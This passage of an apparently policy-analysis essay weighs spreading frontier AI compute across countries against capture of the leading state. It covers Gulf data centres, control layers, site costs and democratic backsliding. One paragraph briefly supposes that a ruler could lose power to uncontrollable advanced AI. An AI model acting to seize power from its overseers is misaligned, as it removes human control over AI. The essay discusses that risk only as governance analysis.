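The June suspension is less reassuring. It ended when the department that had imposed the controls withdrew them after negotiations, not through a court or legislature, and the department can impose them again. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that, until Congress acts, American developers can lose their flagship products with little warning. The order took effect in an evening, while the lawsuit over the supply-chain label had been running for months. Internal checks that rely on courts and elections would be of limited use against someone who needed only a few weeks.

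It is easier to find evidence that any state's politics could fail than to estimate how likely that is. Forethought's note on world government cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join a multilateral AGI project, the figure was 31 per cent. That is high enough to take seriously the possibility of political failure in established democracies, although an opinion poll does not measure the risk of a coup. The gap between the two figures is a reason not to choose additional host countries at random.

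### Why capture might last

Dictators have always needed soldiers to fire, officials to collect taxes, and engineers to keep the power on, and any of them may refuse. AI that could do those jobs would remove the need for their consent. It would also make succession easier to manage. Forethought argues that whoever governs the first AGI project will, by default, decide what its systems obey, and will keep that control over the systems that those systems build. A ruler could therefore pass the same loyalties on to each new generation of AI.

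This reasoning assumes that people can reliably make advanced AI do what they want. If they can't, the ruler may lose power to the AI, a different catastrophe that spreading compute among more holders might not prevent. Even if AI is obedient, members of a ruling group could still quarrel, and outsiders might steal or reinvent the technology that keeps the group in power. Nobody can tell from past dictatorships how much weight to give these possibilities, because those dictatorships all depended on human helpers. If capture lasted only decades, diversification would still be worth something, but the stakes would be much lower than its proponents usually suppose.

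### Whether other holders could check a captured state

The checking premise is the one most sensitive to how fast AI improves. A simple model makes the dependence visible. Let A be the level of a holder's AI and C its compute, and suppose that

dA/dt = C × A^φ

The left side is the speed of improvement. The exponent φ measures how much existing AI helps with further AI research. At φ = 0 it doesn't help, and progress depends on compute alone. At φ = 1 an AI that is twice as good improves twice as fast, which produces exponential growth. Suppose two holders both start at A = 1 and neither can copy from the other. The table shows the leader's advantage when its AI has become a thousand times better.

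| How much AI speeds up AI research | Follower has one-fifth of the leader's compute | Follower has three-quarters of it |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (φ = 0) | 5 times | 1.3 times |
| Moderately (φ = ½) | 20 times | 1.7 times |
| Strongly (φ = 1) | 250 times | 5.6 times |

A follower with one-fifth of the leader's compute always takes five times as long to reach a given level, whatever φ is, but φ affects how far the leader gets in the meantime. If φ is above 1, progress accelerates until the leader's level becomes infinite in a finite time, and even a follower with three-quarters of the leader's compute is left far behind. In reality, physical limits would prevent infinite growth, but perhaps too late to matter.

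In the 2025 figures for known clusters, China has roughly one-fifth as much compute as the United States. America's allies are much further back. Abecassis and colleagues use October 2025 data in which the United States has 1,079,000 H100e and the other six members of the G7 have only 79,000 together. On the model above, those six would need almost fourteen times as long as the United States to reach any given level, even if they pooled everything. A share that small would be no check on the leader if AI greatly accelerated its own development. Moving a few more per cent of the world's chips to Europe would not change this, but a bloc with three-quarters of the leader's compute would have a fair chance in every row of the table.

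The model leaves out copying, which can keep followers close to the leader. They now learn from published research, hire each other's staff and download open models. A captured state would probably stop as much of this as it could, and might also sabotage its rivals.

If defence takes far fewer resources than attack, a holder does not have to match the leader. Nuclear deterrence works similarly, since a state that is sure it can retaliate can deter a war without being able to win it. That protection would disappear if the leader learned to disarm its rivals without a fight, which Forethought thinks superintelligence might make possible. No one knows whether the balance will shift towards attack or defence, and the answer may differ for missiles, computer networks and biology.

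Some of the strongest checks on the leading state have little to do with holding compute. Forethought suggests that other countries could threaten war, or withhold essential components for making semiconductors, until the leader gave them access to its model weights. The Netherlands could stop exporting lithography machines even if it had few AI chips. But an embargo only prevents the leader from getting more chips, and the ones it has already installed keep running. If the world's stock of compute keeps doubling in less than a year, an embargo would hurt the leader within a year or two. That is soon enough if AI progress is gradual, but too late if the leader can reach superintelligence by improving software on its existing hardware. Holding compute also makes the threat more valuable to the state making it, because a state that obtains the weights needs chips to run them.

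The history of encryption is a more encouraging case for proponents. The Atlantic Council recounts how the United States classified strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, so foreign customers got deliberately weakened products. The controls gave way because open-source alternatives made them hard to enforce, European countries acted together, and American companies were losing sales. Alternative suppliers had in effect checked American policy. Similar competitive pressure appeared in June 2026, when critics of the Fable 5 suspension complained that it was giving Chinese open-source developers time to catch up. However, frontier AI requires an enormous data centre, while a small team can write encryption software on ordinary computers. A faction with an automated economy could also ignore lost sales, because it would not depend on taxpayers and voters as a government does.

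Other holders must also be willing to resist. A captured leading state could offer its rivals access to its models, protection and trade, and it could approach them one at a time. Several European governments joined an American supply-chain agreement in the middle of a dispute over access to American models. Their caution suggests that a small holder would rather negotiate than fight, but it is weak evidence of what a state with a third of the world's compute would do, because these governments had no comparable models of their own to fall back on.

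Measures against a runaway leader could also start before anything goes wrong. Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought propose outside oversight of how the leading project trains and uses its AI, cheap access for everyone to models near the best, and a duty to sell other projects the weights of any model trained with at most a tenth of the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) used for the leader's best. They believe such measures, if well implemented, could make a decisive advantage very unlikely. All of them depend on a government that enforces them against the leader, and a captured government would have strong reason to stop. It could not take back weights that foreign holders were already running on their own chips, although each extra copy would give thieves another chance to steal them.

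## Location, ownership and control: what the Gulf data centres show

Foreign holders can keep a model running against the wishes of a captured leading state only if nobody in that state can stop their machines. Putting the machines abroad does not guarantee this, because an order like the American one of June 2026 binds the company wherever its servers are. Whether France or the United Arab Emirates (UAE) counts as a separate asset in the portfolio depends on who can switch off, seize, inspect or repurpose the data centres there.

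### Five layers of control

Territory is the most visible layer of control. The host state controls the electricity and the police, so it can shut down a data centre, seize the machines or send in inspectors. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that it can tax the operator and require it to work with local partners. The state can also occupy a site quickly, but training a model there is harder because it needs passwords, software and engineers who know how the cluster works.

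The operator is the company that runs the machines day to day or rents them out as a cloud service. It can usually shut them down from another continent, move capacity between customers and see how much each one uses. It loses these powers if the host state locks out its staff and cuts its network connection.

The manufacturer and the government that licenses its exports control the supply of chips. They have little control over chips already installed, but they can block further shipments, and an export licence can require inspections or rule out certain customers. Operators replace servers every three to six years, so a site cut off from new chips could run for some time, but it would lose importance much sooner. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a site whose stock stays fixed has 40 per cent of its original share after one year and 16 per cent after two.

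The developer controls the weights and updates, so it can withdraw its model or stop improving it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect any local version to fall behind without the provider's help. A state that loses access could train its own model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would cost three to five billion dollars in capital and need 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Because better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, a determined state can always build a model as capable as those of the year before. Such a model would be good enough for routine work such as tax administration, though perhaps not for resisting a rival whose AI is improving quickly.

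Legal reach is a government's authority over companies based in its territory, wherever they operate. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes two principles of international law that can conflict when a company operates abroad. The territorial principle gives a state authority over what happens in its territory, and the nationality principle gives it authority over its own citizens and companies abroad. The United States and China both have laws that make their companies hand over data stored in other countries. A legal claim gives a government actual control only if the government can enforce it or the company cooperates.

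| Layer | Who holds it | Switch off | Seize | Inspect | Redirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | host state | yes | yes | yes | only with skilled staff |
| Operator | cloud or data-centre company | yes, remotely | no | usage, though not always content | yes |
| Chip supply | chip maker and its government | slowly, by refusing new chips | no | through licence conditions | through licence conditions |
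| Weights and updates | model developer | its own model | no | use of its own model | by changing the model |
| Legal reach | home government of any company involved | by order to the company | no | by demanding records | by order to the company |

Several of these parties can stop a data centre on their own, but to run one against the wishes of all the others, a party must control every layer. A host state therefore gets a veto just by having the building on its land, though independence is much harder to achieve.

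### Who runs the data centres outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure the operator layer. They asked an AI search tool whether each of 193 countries had any sovereign compute projects, such as data centres, supercomputers or government clouds. Where the tool found nothing clear, they searched by hand, and they reviewed every entry. By the third quarter of 2024 they had found 775 existing or planned projects, worth $360 billion, in 123 countries. A company counted as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Few projects publish their chip counts, so the researchers used investment as a rough measure of compute.

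| Operator | Projects | Investment | AI projects | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese (including sites in China) | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, other countries | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects account for nearly half of the investment. Among projects with a known operator, the American share of investment is about 75 per cent. Richardson and colleagues put the share under foreign operators at about 53 per cent, but that figure includes Chinese companies' sites inside China. Without those sites, it is about 49 per cent. Chip design is even more concentrated, since every AI project with public details about its GPUs used American designs.

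The researchers then estimated how much of the world's compute American law might reach. Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, puts 54 per cent of worldwide capacity in the United States. Adding the American-run share of the rest gives

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 ≈ 0.76

Using the 56 per cent figure for AI data centres instead of 48 per cent puts American reach at 80 per cent. Even that may be too low, since Epoch AI estimates that 72 per cent of AI compute is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. If American companies run 56 per cent of the remaining 18 per cent, American reach is about 82 per cent. In the portfolio formula, uncorrelated shares of 72, 10 and 18 per cent are equivalent to about 1.8 independent bets. Counting the American-run sites as American reduces that to less than 1.5.

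These numbers are rough because the operator of more than a third of the investment is unknown, the data on China are thin, and data collection ended before the Gulf agreements of 2025. Counting every American-run site as American also overstates American control, since a host government could resist an order from Washington. But the usual national shares overstate the host's control, because they count a site run by a foreign company as entirely the host's.

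### The Gulf agreements

Shortly before President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, his administration withdrew a Biden-era rule that had restricted chip sales to many countries, including the UAE, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi under a new agreement between the two governments, with work starting on the first gigawatt. Five gigawatts is nearly a third of the combined IT power of the 99 sites on Epoch AI's list in late November 2026.

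The Emirati company G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, so the people who govern the territory also own the builder. According to TechRepublic's *In 'Major Milestone,' US and UAE Team Up*, American firms help operate the campus, the two governments jointly regulate access, and only large American technology companies and approved cloud providers may use the computing power.

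The first gigawatt is a cluster called Stargate UAE. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* lists G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners and gives 2026 as the expected date for the first 200 megawatts. OpenAI presents the programme behind it as a way for governments to build "sovereign AI capability in coordination with the U.S. government", but this phrase doesn't specify which government would prevail if they disagreed. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China. Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) reports that it also promised to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it puts into the Abu Dhabi project. Half of the Emirati money would therefore add to the concentration of compute in the United States.

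Saudi Arabia's counterpart to G42 is Humain, which is owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. UA.News' *从石油到人工智能* (2026) describes a deal between Humain and Nvidia for up to 500 megawatts over five years, beginning with 18,000 chips. In the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية, *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports Humain's plans for more than 6 gigawatts and a first funding round of $2.5 billion.

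For over a year, American export licences were the main limit on both companies. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had mentioned 600,000 over three years in a press release. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors for the two companies. Just Security estimates that this is enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. The department attached security and reporting conditions, and by July 2026 only a first batch had reached G42.

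On 14 July the department moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the export category for close American allies. Its reason, quoted in the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, was the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner. G42 can now buy advanced chips without the earlier conditions. Just Security points out that this also removed limits on remote use by Chinese customers, which were part of the licences. It notes financial ties between G42's royal owner and the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, and says a later administration might reverse the decision. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company with mostly American investors. If they keep that promise, the UAE will have easier access to chips but will also come further under American legal authority.

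### Which layers have to move

If a faction captured the US government and ordered American companies to cut off the UAE, OpenAI would have to withdraw its models, Oracle would have to end its services, and Nvidia would have to stop shipping chips. The Emirati government would still have the buildings, the electricity and the installed chips. Its engineers could probably restart the machines with openly released models or ones G42 had trained. In late 2026, the UAE would then have at most 200 megawatts, about a sixth of the power of Colossus 2, and would not have OpenAI's weights.

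The UAE's cyber security chief, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, seems aware of the problem. In Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026), he calls for securing data centres as "sovereign assets" from the first design drawing and says protection must extend to every vendor with remote access. On an American-operated campus, those vendors include the operators.

To check a captured leading state, a second country needs data centres on its own territory, an operator outside the leading state's legal reach, and weights it can run without permission. All of these must be in place before the crisis. A chip supply can follow up to a year or two later if the country already has a large stock installed. A Paris data centre built around the French developer Mistral, in which the Emirati fund MGX has invested, comes closer to meeting these conditions than the Abu Dhabi campus does,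 although France has no substitute for foreign chips.

A host country needs less control over a data centre to veto its use than to direct it. The analyst Anton Leicht argues in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* that a bloc able to take 10 per cent of the world's inference compute offline could push up prices everywhere, much as members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, can with a small share of supply. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make the same comparison with oil. The host could also enforce a contract by closing a developer's local data centre if the developer stopped serving the country.

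This leverage works better in a trade dispute than against a captured government. At a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, new construction replaces a lost tenth of the world's compute in about six weeks. Those weeks could be very expensive for a company with customers to serve, but a faction that wanted the remaining compute for itself could disconnect the customers.

### The strikes and the redesign

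The war between Iran and the United States and Israel began in February 2026. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) recounts that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres on 1 March, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut the power, and the fire-suppression systems then caused water damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. After a ceasefire collapsed in July, Iranian missiles hit Amazon sites in Bahrain again. Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September.

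In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of its supposed location, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report of 11 September. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has itself been an Iranian target.

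Reuters reported in the same article that the UAE was revising its plans. The original design was a single campus of 10 square miles, but four of Reuters' six sources said the project would now probably become a network of data centres across the country. The first gigawatt would stay where it is, with extra protection. Officials are considering air defences, electronic jamming and underground construction, and might put the most sensitive data inside mountains in the north and north-east. G42 replied that work was going as planned and that it kept the details under review. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to a decision, or what it would add to the cost.

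Analysts disagree about how well data centres can be protected. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (2026), Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute notes that only 150 of Iran's 2,201 ballistic missiles and 253 of its 5,208 drones had got through by 6 May, and concludes that defending data centres is feasible. But that means nearly 5 per cent of the drones got through. If drones get through independently at that rate, an attacker who sends 20 has about a 63 per cent chance of landing at least one. Brookings points out that damage to cooling, transformers or generators can take a whole cluster offline, and doubts that hardening is reliable against long campaigns with cheap drones.

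Spreading the campus across several sites would reduce that danger without diversifying political control. Every site would still be under the same Emirati government, and the partners, chips and models would presumably be the same too. The earlier formula for independent bets, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), can be used to measure the difference. Suppose that five equal sites have a correlation of 0.2 in their exposure to missiles. They would then count as 5/1.8, or about 2.8, independent bets against missiles. They would count as only one bet against a political failure in Abu Dhabi, because the correlation for that risk is 1.

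Building in more countries can also increase physical risk, as the Gulf projects did by putting new capacity within range of Iranian drones. Smaller, dispersed sites are also less suited to large training runs than to inference. Bunkers protect whoever controls them, so if the host government were captured, foreign states would find a data centre inside a mountain harder to disable.

By late 2026 the first phase, of 200 megawatts, was nearly finished, according to an executive at a state-owned AI company quoted in El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. The executive says that work "never stopped". The other 4.8 gigawatts are much less certain. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the full campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

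The commercial relationship has continued despite the war. In November OpenAI signed agreements with Abu Dhabi's government, investment funds and energy companies. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that Gulf funds were also discussing taking part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A large investor in OpenAI may gain influence over the company, but it cannot overrule an American export order.

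### What it costs to build elsewhere

For a company choosing a site, speed matters more than cheap power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries over a twelve-year life, accounting for construction, chips, electricity, taxes and revenue. In the United States, such a site would be worth roughly $10 billion. The table shows how much of that value various setbacks would remove.

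| Setback for a US site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | about $550 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | about $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Delay is expensive because a 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. Getting from approval to running chips takes about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. Other costs vary less between countries, since computing equipment accounts for about 80 per cent of capital spending and has a similar price everywhere. The estimates rely on public data, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues trust the trends more than any single number. A 100-megawatt site is also well below the size that frontier training now needs.

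Before the war, the UAE came first in the model, with returns 3.5 per cent above those in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues then tried two war scenarios:

- In a short war, construction takes six months longer, costs other than computing equipment rise by 10 per cent, and war insurance costs 0.5 per cent of capital spending a year. The UAE falls to 1.7 per cent below the United States.
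- In a long war, the delay is a year, those construction costs rise by 20 per cent, and insurance costs 1 per cent. The UAE falls to sixth place, 7.8 per cent below the United States.

Both scenarios may be too mild. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf rose to $5 million for $100 million of cover. If that price is annual and were to last, insurance would cost several times what even the long-war scenario assumes.

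Still, 7.8 per cent of $10 billion is about $780 million, which a government could afford to cover if it wanted a second host badly enough. Lost time is harder to make up for, because the world's compute is growing 2.5-fold a year. A German site that opens 18 months after an American one starts with only about a quarter of the share of world compute it would have had by opening at the same time. Builders usually install chips last, so the later site could recover some of that share by using newer chips.

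Buyers also have to trust the host. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank working paper, models trade in computing services among 85 countries. Hardware makes up about 90 per cent of the cost, so production costs differ by only 12 to 20 per cent between countries. When the model adds a premium for buyers' distrust of a foreign government, low-cost developing countries lose nearly all their potential exports to the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in the model but has only 5 megawatts of installed capacity.

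If a local operator pays 10 percentage points more for capital than a large American cloud company, each GPU-hour costs about 29 cents more, roughly four times the spread in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers. Lokshin concludes that the binding constraint is credible institutions, including enforceable data rules, stable regulation and political alignment with the buyers.

If left to the market, compute will go abroad mainly to countries that American and European customers already trust. This makes diversification harder, because those countries' politics may be closely tied to those of the United States. The most independent hosts are likely to pay the highest premium.

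### Moving a developer

If data centres abroad remain under American control because American companies run them, an ally might try to attract the companies themselves. Some Europeans suggested doing this with Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026. Leicht thinks it could not work any time soon.

If Anthropic left the United States, it would lose most of its compute. It had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online at one American campus, while all of Europe's public AI computers together had around 57,000 accelerators, and the EU's planned AI "gigafactories" would not open before 2028. The US government could use export controls to stop Anthropic from renting American machines remotely or taking chips with it. Leicht expects that the government would do so, given how harshly it had already treated the company. Anthropic would also give up the world's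 deepest capital market as it was preparing to go public. Leicht warns that even making the offer could hurt Anthropic by helping its opponents in Washington call it disloyal.

He proposes a gradual alternative, in which allied democracies attract a sizeable minority of American developers' compute and business through long government contracts, faster construction and rules that let developers train models locally. Otherwise, he says, a developer could have a large foreign presence and still keep everything important at home. He also wants Washington to set some limits on what moves, because he expects it to block anything that looks like a raid on its industry. The plan would give allies more bargaining power, and perhaps staff and experience they could use later. But as long as Washington sets the limits, it wouldn't provide a developer that could defy a captured American government.

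### What an overseas site puts at risk

Brookings approaches the question from the side of American national security, in a scoping paper with funding from Google.org. It lists four risks of building frontier data centres abroad:

- Spies, criminals or insiders might steal weights and chips, or sabotage the systems.
- Local law might force companies to disclose data or change how they operate.
- Host states might gain leverage over the United States that would be expensive to undo.
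- Enemies might attack the site, and no agreement with the host can guarantee its physical safety.

Almost everyone would count theft and attack as dangers, and stolen weights could end up with holders nobody chose. Foreign legal authority and host leverage are different, because proponents of diversification want them. A site where the host had neither would be safer for Washington, but it would not protect against a failure of American politics.

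Brookings is open to building data centres overseas but thinks the choice should depend on the kind of work, the country and the operator. Inference benefits from being close to users, while training can happen almost anywhere, so an American government worried about security could send inference abroad and keep training at home. Host countries would then get fast service and some power to disrupt it, but the ability to develop the next generation of models would remain in one political system.

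## Allied democracies only, or rivals too

Choosing a second host for frontier compute involves a tradeoff between reliability and independence from the United States. The foreign hosts that American customers trust most may fail when the United States does. A country with very different politics is more likely to act independently, but its government may already be worse.

### How much worse a second host can be

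Take the square-root value function again, with a 0.9 chance that the United States goes well, and give half of the compute to a second host that goes well with probability q, independently of the United States. Both go well with probability 0.9q, and exactly one does with probability 0.9 − 0.8q. Half the compute in good hands is worth √½, or about 0.707, so the expected value is

0.9q + 0.707 × (0.9 − 0.8q) ≈ 0.636 + 0.334q

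This matches the 0.9 of a sole American host when q is about 0.79, the break-even point given earlier. If the second host goes well only 60 per cent of the time, the score falls to about 0.84. The United States usually stays healthy in this example, and when it does, a weak partner often wastes half of the world's compute.

A poor host does less damage if its share is small:

| Chance that the second host goes well | Score with an equal split | Largest share it can hold before the score drops below 0.9 |
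|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.937 | any |
| 0.8 | 0.904 | 55% |
| 0.7 | 0.870 | 24% |
| 0.6 | 0.837 | 11% |
| 0.4 | 0.770 | 2% |

The last column makes bad hosts look better than they are. Under the square root, a tenth of the world's compute is worth almost a third as much as all of it, which is far too high if a captured leading state can overrun a holder of that size.

Correlation makes allies less useful, but it must be high before a rival becomes the better choice. If two hosts each fail one time in ten and their correlation is 0.5, the probability that one fails when the other does is 0.55. An equal split between them scores 0.919, and an independent host would need to go well 84 per cent of the time to do as well. An ally that always failed along with the United States would add nothing, but an independent host would still have to reach 79 per cent to be worth half the compute. A host that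 never failed at the same time as the United States would need to reach 76 per cent.

### Do democracies fail together?

Democracies fail together to some extent. Samuel Huntington's *The Third Wave* (1991) identified three waves of democratisation, which began in 1828, 1943 and 1974, and two periods of reversal, from 1922 to 1942 and from 1958 to 1975. Italy, Germany and Spain lost their democracies in the first reversal, while Britain, Sweden and the United States kept theirs.

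In *Diffusion Is No Illusion* (2006), Daniel Brinks and Michael Coppedge used data from 1972 to 1996 to study how regime change spreads between countries. They found that countries tended to move towards the average level of democracy among bordering states, and in the direction most of the world was moving. Countries in the American sphere of influence tended to become more democratic. That influence was benign while American democracy was stable, but it might not remain so if American democracy failed.

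The latest evidence comes from *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) by the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg. V-Dem scores countries from 0 to 1 on a Liberal Democracy Index and calls a country "autocratizing" if it is in sustained decline. The report puts 44 countries in that category, including seven EU members. Democracy Without Borders lists the ten new ones as Cambodia, Croatia, Kuwait, Madagascar, Slovakia, Slovenia, Togo and three G7 members, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States.

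The new cases are concentrated among likely hosts. The EU countries, Britain and the United States number 29, and three were already on the list. Six of the other 26 joined it, or 23 per cent. Elsewhere among the 179 countries V-Dem covers, about 3 per cent of those not already on the list joined. If the ten new cases had been spread at random, about two would be expected in the EU, Britain and the United States.

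One year of data is not enough to estimate a correlation, and harsh autocracies have little democracy left to lose. The United States also declined in a separate index compiled by Freedom House, with one of the largest falls of any country rated free, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Freedom House's Annual Report Shows the Dire State of Democracy Worldwide*.

A decline on an index is much milder than political capture, so two democracies can deteriorate together without both being captured. Suppose each of two allies has a 5 per cent chance of capture in calm periods and a 30 per cent chance during a wave of backsliding, and that one period in five is a wave. Each ally is then captured in 10 per cent of periods, and both are captured in 2 per cent, twice as often as if their risks were independent. Yet the correlation is only 0.11, and an equal split scores 0.933, compared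 with 0.937 for independent hosts.

A portfolio of allied democracies can survive a common wave quite well. Contagion is more dangerous, because a captured American government might support friendly factions abroad or threaten to withdraw military protection from allies that resist it. That could push the correlation to 0.5 or higher, and the effect would not be visible in data on past waves because no such American government has existed. An ally's dependence on Washington may matter more than how similar its institutions are.

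Some political failures are purely local, such as the South Korean president's declaration of martial law in December 2024, which the legislature voted down within hours. But if Brinks and Coppedge are right that countries tend to become about as democratic as their neighbours, spreading the compute hosted outside the United States across several continents would be safer than putting it all in Europe.

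### The case for democracies only

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want frontier compute to stay mainly in democracies because host countries can influence how AI works, including which safety tests it must pass and which uses are legal. They also worry that AI would entrench authoritarian governments. Rulers have needed skilled workers for economic growth, but those workers may demand political rights, and a strong army may become a rival centre of power. Automation could free rulers from both problems and make it cheaper to watch their citizens.

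Some advocates of a coalition of democracies think that democracies need a clear lead in AI but not a monopoly, partly because a close race would tempt them to neglect safety. They propose a loose network whose members would approve one another's AI investments faster and might get better access to chips than outsiders, on terms negotiated with the United States. Together, the members would have resources that the United States lacks on its own. China generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024, but a coalition that included India and the main American allies would be well ahead of China.

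Spreading compute across a coalition of allied democracies would protect much better against a power shortage or local opposition to data centres than against a failure of American politics. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want the United States to lead the coalition and "bind the free world into the U.S. technology ecosystem". They call allied worries about American reliability understandable, but answer that American technology, capital and leadership remain indispensable. They are probably right, but that dependence would make the coalition a weak hedge, because a faction that captured the American government would inherit those ties. The hedge would be stronger if some members had developers and operators outside American legal reach.

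The pool of suitable members may also shrink. According to SweDev's *V-Dem Democracy Report 2026* (2026), only about 7 per cent of the world's people live in liberal democracies. Data centres last for many years, so a coalition that admits countries because they are democratic has to decide what happens to a member's chips if it stops being a democracy.

### Does secrecy make accidents more likely?

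Phillips-Robins and colleagues also argue that authoritarian governments are more likely to cause an AI catastrophe by accident. They point to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and the destruction of the Aral Sea, which they attribute to a lack of transparency, suppression of dissent, centrally set targets and reluctance to report bad news. They quote Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, who thinks authoritarian regimes are "more likely to make unsafe decisions regarding powerful AI systems".

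Chernobyl fits this account well. An accident near Leningrad in 1975 exposed weaknesses in the same reactor design, but the Soviet authorities did not tell the operators at Chernobyl about them. After the explosion in April 1986, the government announced nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. An AI developer under a similar government might hide a model's dangerous behaviour from the people who run other copies of it.

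But democracies have industrial disasters too. A parliamentary commission in Japan called the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident man-made, and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the power company. China operates dozens of reactors and has had no publicly known accident on that scale, although its secrecy makes this record weaker evidence. Two Soviet examples illustrate the mechanism, but they are too few to show how often it operates.

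Japan's openness was most useful after the accident, when investigators could publish what had gone wrong. The same may hold for AI if early accidents are small, since a country with a free press and independent investigators should learn from them faster than one without. If the first serious accident is catastrophic everywhere, learning from it afterwards is no use, and openness helps only through the warnings engineers give beforehand.

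Nuclear operators also had less to hide from competitors than AI developers do. American companies keep many details of their training secret for commercial reasons. Some Chinese developers publish their weights, so outsiders can test the finished models but can't see what happened in training or inside the company. A country's political system is therefore only a rough guide to how much outsiders will learn about its AI developers.

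A country's political system can also change. The V-Dem Institute reports that media censorship is the most common tactic of autocratizing governments, used by 32 of the 44. It also describes American democracy as deteriorating at unprecedented speed. If silencing bad news causes accidents, the risk can rise in a country that was open when the data centres were built. The accident argument is therefore a good reason to prefer open hosts, but it is also a reason to worry about leaving three-quarters of the world's compute in one of them.

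### China as a counterweight

China is already more independent of Washington than any American ally with a large data centre. Chinese companies run its data centres on Chinese territory, and Chinese developers can train and release their own models. Washington could not stop most of this by giving orders to American companies.

Chips are the weak point in China's AI development. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that China's production of AI chips in 2025 was only 1 to 4 per cent of America's, even though the state had put more than $150 billion into the industry since 2014. They quote Tsinghua University researchers who call chips "the one and only physical basis" for developing AI. An effective embargo would therefore slow China's growth.

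Someone worried about an American failure could conclude that China already provides a hedge. It has about 10 per cent of AI compute by location, close to the table's 11 per cent for a host with a 0.6 chance of going well. On those numbers, there is no need to eliminate China's share and no good case for increasing it.

But 0.6 may be much too high. China has no competitive national elections or independent courts, so a strict observer would say that political capture has already happened. On that view, China's compute would not count as well governed. It could still be useful as a counterweight, because a captured American government would find it harder to dictate to the world if another great power could resist.

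If American institutions have a 90 per cent chance of holding, a stronger China is worth having as a counterweight only if the harm it does when they hold is less than a ninth of the benefit it brings when they fail. Suppose that a future under a captured United States has a value of 0 without a Chinese counterweight and 0.3 with one. The counterweight is then worth having only if it lowers the value of a future in which American democracy survives by less than about 0.033. With a 30 per cent chance of American failure, the limit would be about 0.13. People who disagree about strengthening China may therefore be disagreeing about how likely American institutions are to fail.

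With a fifth of the leader's compute, China might fall too far behind to resist, but a share large enough to make it a reliable check would also let it do great harm. The two powers also might not oppose each other, since a captured United States could agree with China to divide up the world.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in 2023, opposes exclusive groups and ideological lines that prevent other countries from developing AI. This objection applies directly to a coalition that would give democracies better access to chips. According to the policy blogger Surasky (2025), the action plan that Premier Li Qiang launched in July 2025 suggests a World AI Cooperation Organization within the UN system and promotes open-source platforms. Surasky sees China's approach as cooperative but centred on state sovereignty. Open models would help countries that fear losing American services,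 and a strong principle of sovereignty would make it harder for outsiders to interfere if a host government fell to a faction.

### Pooling without either superpower

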